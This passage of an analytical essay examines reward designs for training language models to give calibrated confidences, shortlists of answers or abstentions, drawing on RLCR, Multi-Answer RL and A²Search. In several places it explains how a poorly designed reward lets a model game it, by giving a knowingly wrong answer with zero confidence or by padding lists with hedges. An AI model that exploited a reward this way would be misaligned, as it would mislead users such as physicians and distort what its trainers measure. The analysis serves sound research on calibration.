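Listing a second diagnosis improves the score only under u80, and the three-disease shortlist that a physician might want does not come out best under any score in the table. The right number depends on how much a shortlist is worth to the person using it. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) proposes two procedures for learning that value from users.

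These scores also treat every omission as equally serious, although missing appendicitis is worse than missing food poisoning. In 2014, *Credal Model Averaging for classification* noted that there was no way to assess such lists when some mistakes are worse than others. *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (2026) still reports no known extension to unequal rewards that has the desired properties and is quick to compute. When all mistakes are equally serious, the computation is easy because the program only has to sort the options by probability and compare the lists containing the top one, the top two and so on.

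### A price for each wrong answer

A simpler score gives 1 point for each valid answer on the list and subtracts c points for each wrong one. Listing an answer that is right with probability p has an expected value of p − c(1 − p), which is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). The threshold is 1/2 for a penalty of 1 point and 1/4 for a penalty of 1/3. Kalai and colleagues proposed the same threshold for single answers, and here it applies to each item on the list.

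With a penalty of 1, the model should name only appendicitis, and with a penalty of 0.15, which sets the threshold at 0.13, it should name the three most likely diseases. A model that knows the colours should list all seven and leave out brown with either penalty. The developer therefore doesn't have to say in advance whether a question has one right answer or several.

If no answer reaches the threshold, the model does best to abstain by giving an empty list, which scores 0. Under scores such as u65, a model abstains by listing every option, as *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) describes. The physician learns nothing from either list, but with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, listing all four diseases would score 1 − 3 = −2.

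This score, however, keeps rising as the model adds valid answers. Someone who asks for one colour will get seven, and someone who asks for a desert animal may get hundreds. A small penalty per answer doesn't help, because equally certain answers all pass the threshold it sets or all fail it. The score would have to stop rising once the list is as long as the user wanted.

The developer still has to define "right". If a randomly chosen rater decides what is right, a penalty of 1 makes only "toxic" worth listing for the curt comment. If every label in the valid set counts as right and both labels are in it, the same penalty makes both worth listing.

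### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can follow such a threshold only if it can judge its own chance of being right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained language models to state a confidence, q, along with each answer. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. It gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared difference between q and that result. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

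p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is 0 when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right. For the patient, naming appendicitis with a confidence of 0.55 gives an average reward of 0.30, compared with 0.10 for naming it with certainty. Naming kidney infection with a confidence of 0.24 gives 0.06.

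The reward needs the point for correctness because, with the squared error alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards and found that the squared error alone drove accuracy to zero. With the RLCR formula, accuracy was 21.0% and calibration error was 0.06, compared with 16.9% and 0.81 for a reward based only on correctness.

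Damani and colleagues also show that the logarithmic score can't replace the squared error, although both are proper scoring rules. A diagnosis of appendicitis with an honest confidence of 0.55 would earn 0.55 − 0.69 = −0.14 on average, so the model would do better to give a diagnosis it knows is wrong with a confidence of 0, which would earn 0.

In one experiment, Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. Compared with training for correctness alone, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy was about the same (62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% without). On six other datasets, it reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still large. Most of the improvement came from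 the reward. Instructing the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

A model trained with RLCR still gives one answer per response. For the patient, RLCR favours "appendicitis, 0.55", and the physician has to guess what the other 0.45 covers.

### How a model settles on a favourite

Suppose a reward gives 1 point for any one colour of the rainbow. A model that always answers "red" earns 1 point per question, and so does a model that gives each of the seven colours equally often. Although both models earn the same reward, training can favour one correct answer over another. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, each answer's raw score changes on average in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. If a model answers "red" with probability 0.4, "blue" with 0.2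 and "brown" with 0.4, the average reward is 0.6. The changes are then proportional to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for red, 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for blue and 0.4 × (−0.6) = −0.24 for brown.

As with the partial-label loss, red's lead over blue grows until the wrong answers have almost disappeared, and no reward then restores blue. This happens even when red and blue earn the same reward, whereas the collapse that a reward model trained on preferences can cause requires a gap between their rewards.

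If the answer key lists only one colour, the reward favours collapse, because the model earns the most by always giving the colour that appears most often in answer keys. Ordinary training on example responses has a similar problem. *Escaping the Mode Lottery* (2026) points out that training on one response per prompt may repeatedly show a model one plausible kind of answer and hide other valid ones. It recommends training on several responses per prompt and gives a test for when the extra responses are worthwhile.

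### Training a model to give three answers

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards a whole list of answers. Its opening example is a patient with fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, who might have appendicitis or a kidney stone. In its method, Multi-Answer RL, the model reasons once and then gives exactly K different answers. The basic reward is the number of valid answers, or zero if any two answers on the list are the same. In a second version, which extends RLCR to lists, the model also gives its confidence in each answer, and the average squared confidence error is subtracted from the reward.

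They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to give three answers per question on three datasets. DDXPlus describes patients' symptoms and accepts any diagnosis from a list of plausible ones. A modified HotpotQA has one right answer per question, but the researchers removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to find it. MBPP consists of short programming tasks, for which many different programs can pass the tests. For comparison, they trained the same model to give one answer and sampled three separate responses. These are the results for the reward without confidences:

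| Dataset | Average correct, one-answer training | Average correct, three-answer training | Top answer right, one-answer training | Top answer right, three-answer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Questions with missing paragraphs | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Coding | 0.98 | 1.35 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

Models trained to give three answers found more correct answers on every dataset than models trained to give one. They also used less text because they didn't repeat their reasoning for each answer. Three diagnoses took 677 tokens (pieces of words) instead of 1,191. When Puri and colleagues collected 30 diagnoses per patient from each model, the one-answer model gave about four different diagnoses and the three-answer model gave about eight.

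However, the "average correct" figures are hard to interpret. The printed formula divides the number of correct answers by three, so the result can't exceed 1, yet the table's figure for coding is 1.35. That figure must be the number of correct answers out of three, which would mean 45% of the programs worked.

It is unclear whether the diagnosis figures are shares of answers that are correct. The one-answer model's top answer is picked at random from its three samples, so its accuracy should equal the share of samples that are correct. The table gives 0.50 for the accuracy and 0.62 for the other figure, which suggests that 0.62 isn't a share. But in another experiment with the diagnoses, the reported figure falls from 0.78 to 0.62 as the list grows from two answers to five, while the number of correct answers rises, according to the text. Both can be true only if those figures are shares.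 The comparison between the two kinds of training may still be sound, but the table doesn't establish how many of the three diagnoses were right.

### The answer at the top of the list

On diagnosis, the accuracy of the top answer fell by 8 percentage points, and by 12 in the version with confidences. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that training for one answer still gives better top answers. This may be because their reward ignores order. A list gets the same reward whether the right diagnosis is first or third, so the reward doesn't train the model to put its best answer first.

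Developers could reward a model separately for proposing several answers and for giving a final one. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trains one model to write several candidate solutions and then combine them into a final answer. The model earns one reward if at least one candidate is right and another if the final answer is right. A medical model could likewise earn one reward for a shortlist of diagnoses and another for the diagnosis it would act on.

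The large improvement in coding is partly due to a weak comparison. Before any extra training, the original model got its first program right 34% of the time when asked for three, compared with 29% after one-answer training. Multi-Answer RL still beat both, at 49%. The programs may differ less than the diversity scores suggest, because the researchers counted two programs as different if their syntax differed. In one printed example, two of the three programs convert both numbers to text and compare the lengths. The only difference is that one stores the lengths first and the other stores the text.

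The effect on confidence was also mixed. Adding two more answers lowered the top answer's calibration error from 0.02 to 0.01 on diagnosis and from 0.53 to 0.37 on coding, but raised it from 0.13 to 0.31 on the questions with missing paragraphs. Puri and colleagues found that the model's three confidences tended to add up to 1, even though the right answer was on the list less than 30% of the time. A well-calibrated model would usually have left most of the probability for answers it hadn't named.

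### When wrong answers are free

Multi-Answer RL sets the penalty for a wrong answer, c, to zero and fixes the length of the list. A model trained to list three answers has to add two wrong cities to Paris when asked for the capital of France, and it still earns the highest possible reward. When asked for the colours of the rainbow, it has to stop at three. The experiments therefore show that training can make a model give more correct answers, but they can't show whether it would stop after the correct ones if it could choose the list's length.

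Giving a confidence for each answer partly solves the problem. A model could write "Paris, 0.98" and give the other two cities 0.01 each, and it would lose almost no reward for including them. In principle, confidences could also distinguish a model's doubt from a case where several answers are right. Three diagnoses at 0.55, 0.24 and 0.17 would mean one is true and the model is unsure which, while three colours at 0.98 each would mean all are right.

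The experiments don't test this, because the developers built the distinction between one right answer and several into the reward. On the dataset with one right answer per question, a list of answers lost its reward for following the required format if its confidences added up to more than 1. On the diagnosis dataset, where several answers could be right, the total could exceed 1, but it is exactly 1 in both printed examples.

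### Letting the model choose the length

Saparina and Lapata let their model give up to five answers and rewarded it for recall on ambiguous requests and precision on clear ones. This worked fairly well on database requests, where the model found 82.4% of the valid answers to ambiguous requests and 74.7% of its answers to clear requests were right. On questions about a passage of text, it found 78.1% of the valid answers to ambiguous questions, but only 40.7% of its answers to clear questions were right. Ordinary training on example answers gave 48.1% and 70.6% on the same passage questions. Much of the gain on ambiguous questions therefore came with extra answers to clear ones. Saparina and Lapata argue that when safety is at stake, giving too many interpretations is better than silently choosing the wrong one.

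The mixture of training questions may have encouraged this. Suppose a model is sure of one answer and thinks a second is valid only if the question is ambiguous, which has probability a. Listing both answers earns 1 if the question is ambiguous and 1/2 if it is clear, for an average of (1 + a)/2. Listing only the first earns 1/2 if the question is ambiguous and 1 if it is clear, for an average of 1 − a/2, so listing both is better when a is above 1/2. Saparina and Lapata repeated the ambiguous examples until they outnumbered the clear ones by three to one, so a model that couldn't tell them apart would do best by always listing both. In the test on passages, only about one question in eight was ambiguous. The same mixture did less harm on database requests, perhaps because a program could check each answer exactly.

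In *A²Search*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) use one reward for all questions, so the model doesn't gain or lose by guessing which rule applies. They trained models to search Wikipedia and give as many answers as the evidence supports. To find valid answers missing from the existing answer keys, they ran five search models 16 times each on 49,938 questions. Four language models then checked the evidence for every new answer, and the researchers kept those that at least three supported. This added alternative answers to 19% of the questions. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 of the accepted answers and agreed with 96%.

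The reward is 0.1 if no listed answer is valid and 1 − α(1 − F1) if at least one is. The weight α controls how much an imperfect list lowers the reward. With α at 0.8, the model soon gave close to one answer per question. With α at 0.2, it hedged by listing more and more answers so that at least one would be right. The researchers chose 0.4, which led to a moderate number of answers.

This pattern follows from the formula. For the patient with abdominal pain, the expected reward is highest with all four diagnoses when α is 0.2, with three when it is 0.4, and with two, by a tiny margin, when it is 0.8. Under plain F1, it is highest with only one. The difference arises because the first valid answer raises the reward from 0.1 to at least 1 − α, which makes it worth lengthening a list just to avoid having no valid answer.

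With α at 0.4, the 7-billion-parameter model gave an average of 1.51 answers per question. On four multi-step reasoning benchmarks, its average F1 was 48.4%, compared with 44.4% for a model trained on the same questions with one answer each. This is good evidence that training on several answers helps, particularly since these benchmarks accept only one answer and so penalise extra ones.

It is weaker evidence that the model knows when a question has several answers. Zhang, Niu and colleagues also estimated how many questions in each benchmark have a valid alternative answer. The table compares this with how often the model gave more than one:

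| Benchmark | Questions with a verified alternative | Questions to which the model gave several answers |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 19.7% | 47.1% |
| Natural Questions | 12.7% | 25.8% |
| HotpotQA | 11.1% | 27.8% |
| TriviaQA | 7.0% | 15.4% |

The model gave several answers most often on the benchmark with the most alternatives, so it responded to ambiguity. But on all seven benchmarks where the researchers estimated how often alternatives exist, it gave several answers 1.7 to 2.5 times as often as they found alternatives. Some of the extra answers may be valid ones that their strict check missed. Others are probably hedges, which α lets the model include without losing much reward.

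Developers can also penalize long responses. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), a model talks to a simulated user and can answer, give several answers or ask what the user meant. The reward falls with each question the model asks and each word in its final answer. Asking is worthwhile if the expected gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty. The penalty per word discourages a list of twenty guesses, but it is the same whether the words are right or wrong.

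### Do models respond to the price?

The formulas assume that a model compares its confidence with the threshold, but experiments on abstention suggest that training doesn't teach models to do this precisely. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) gave 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and trained separate models with different rewards for abstaining. With a reward of −1 for abstaining, answering is never worse than abstaining, and the model answered nearly every question. With −0.9, it should have declined only when its chance of being right was below 5%, but the share of questions answered dropped abruptly. Raising the reward further, to −0.75, −0.5 and 0, should have moved the threshold to 12.5%, 25% and 50%, but the models all behaved much alike.

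*TIAR* (2026) criticises the usual rewards of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for abstaining, because they fix the confidence threshold for answering at 0.5 however hard the questions are. *TIAR* instead adjusts the reward for abstaining on a question according to how often the model's attempts at it succeed.

Stating the threshold in the prompt would be more flexible, but it isn't clear that making the training reward depend on that threshold helps. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), doing so improved the average score by 0.036, with a 99% interval from −0.022 to 0.084. In a model trained without such a reward, raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 also reduced the share of questions answered, but only by about two percentage points.

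Part of the difficulty may be that these rewards score each question separately. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a reward computed from the model's confidence and correctness across many questions. In its mathematics experiments, removing the squared-error term did little harm, but removing the cross-question reward made the model much worse at choosing which questions to answer. A similar comparison could help with lists, since a model has to rank answers to different questions against each other, such as its third diagnosis for one patient and its second colour for another question. None of these abstention experiments rewarded lists, so they show only that a penalty that is correct in theory may not produce the intended behaviour.

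### An experiment on lists

A direct test would train copies of one model on the same mixture of questions. Some questions would have one right answer that the model knows, some would have several right answers, and others would have one true answer that the evidence doesn't settle. One copy would always give three answers, as in Multi-Answer RL. The others could give any number, including none, and each would have a different penalty per wrong answer (1/9, 1/3 or 1). The prompts wouldn't indicate the type of question, and people would check every listed answer, because an incomplete answer key would count valid answers as hedges.

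If the penalties work, the model should list only answers whose chance of being right is above 10%, 25% and 50% respectively. To check this, the researchers could group the listed answers by stated confidence and see whether the least confident group is right about 10%, 25% or 50% of the time, depending on the penalty. Lists for the patient should get shorter as the penalty rises, while lists of colours should stay the same. On questions with one known answer, the model should give only that answer, whatever the penalty.

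The researchers should also repeat the training with different proportions of clear and ambiguous questions. If a model lists more answers to clear questions because it trained on more ambiguous ones, it has learned how often to hedge rather than when several answers are right. They should also compare the model's top answer with that of a copy trained to give only one, since a longer list isn't worth having if the physician acts on the first diagnosis and that diagnosis is wrong more often.
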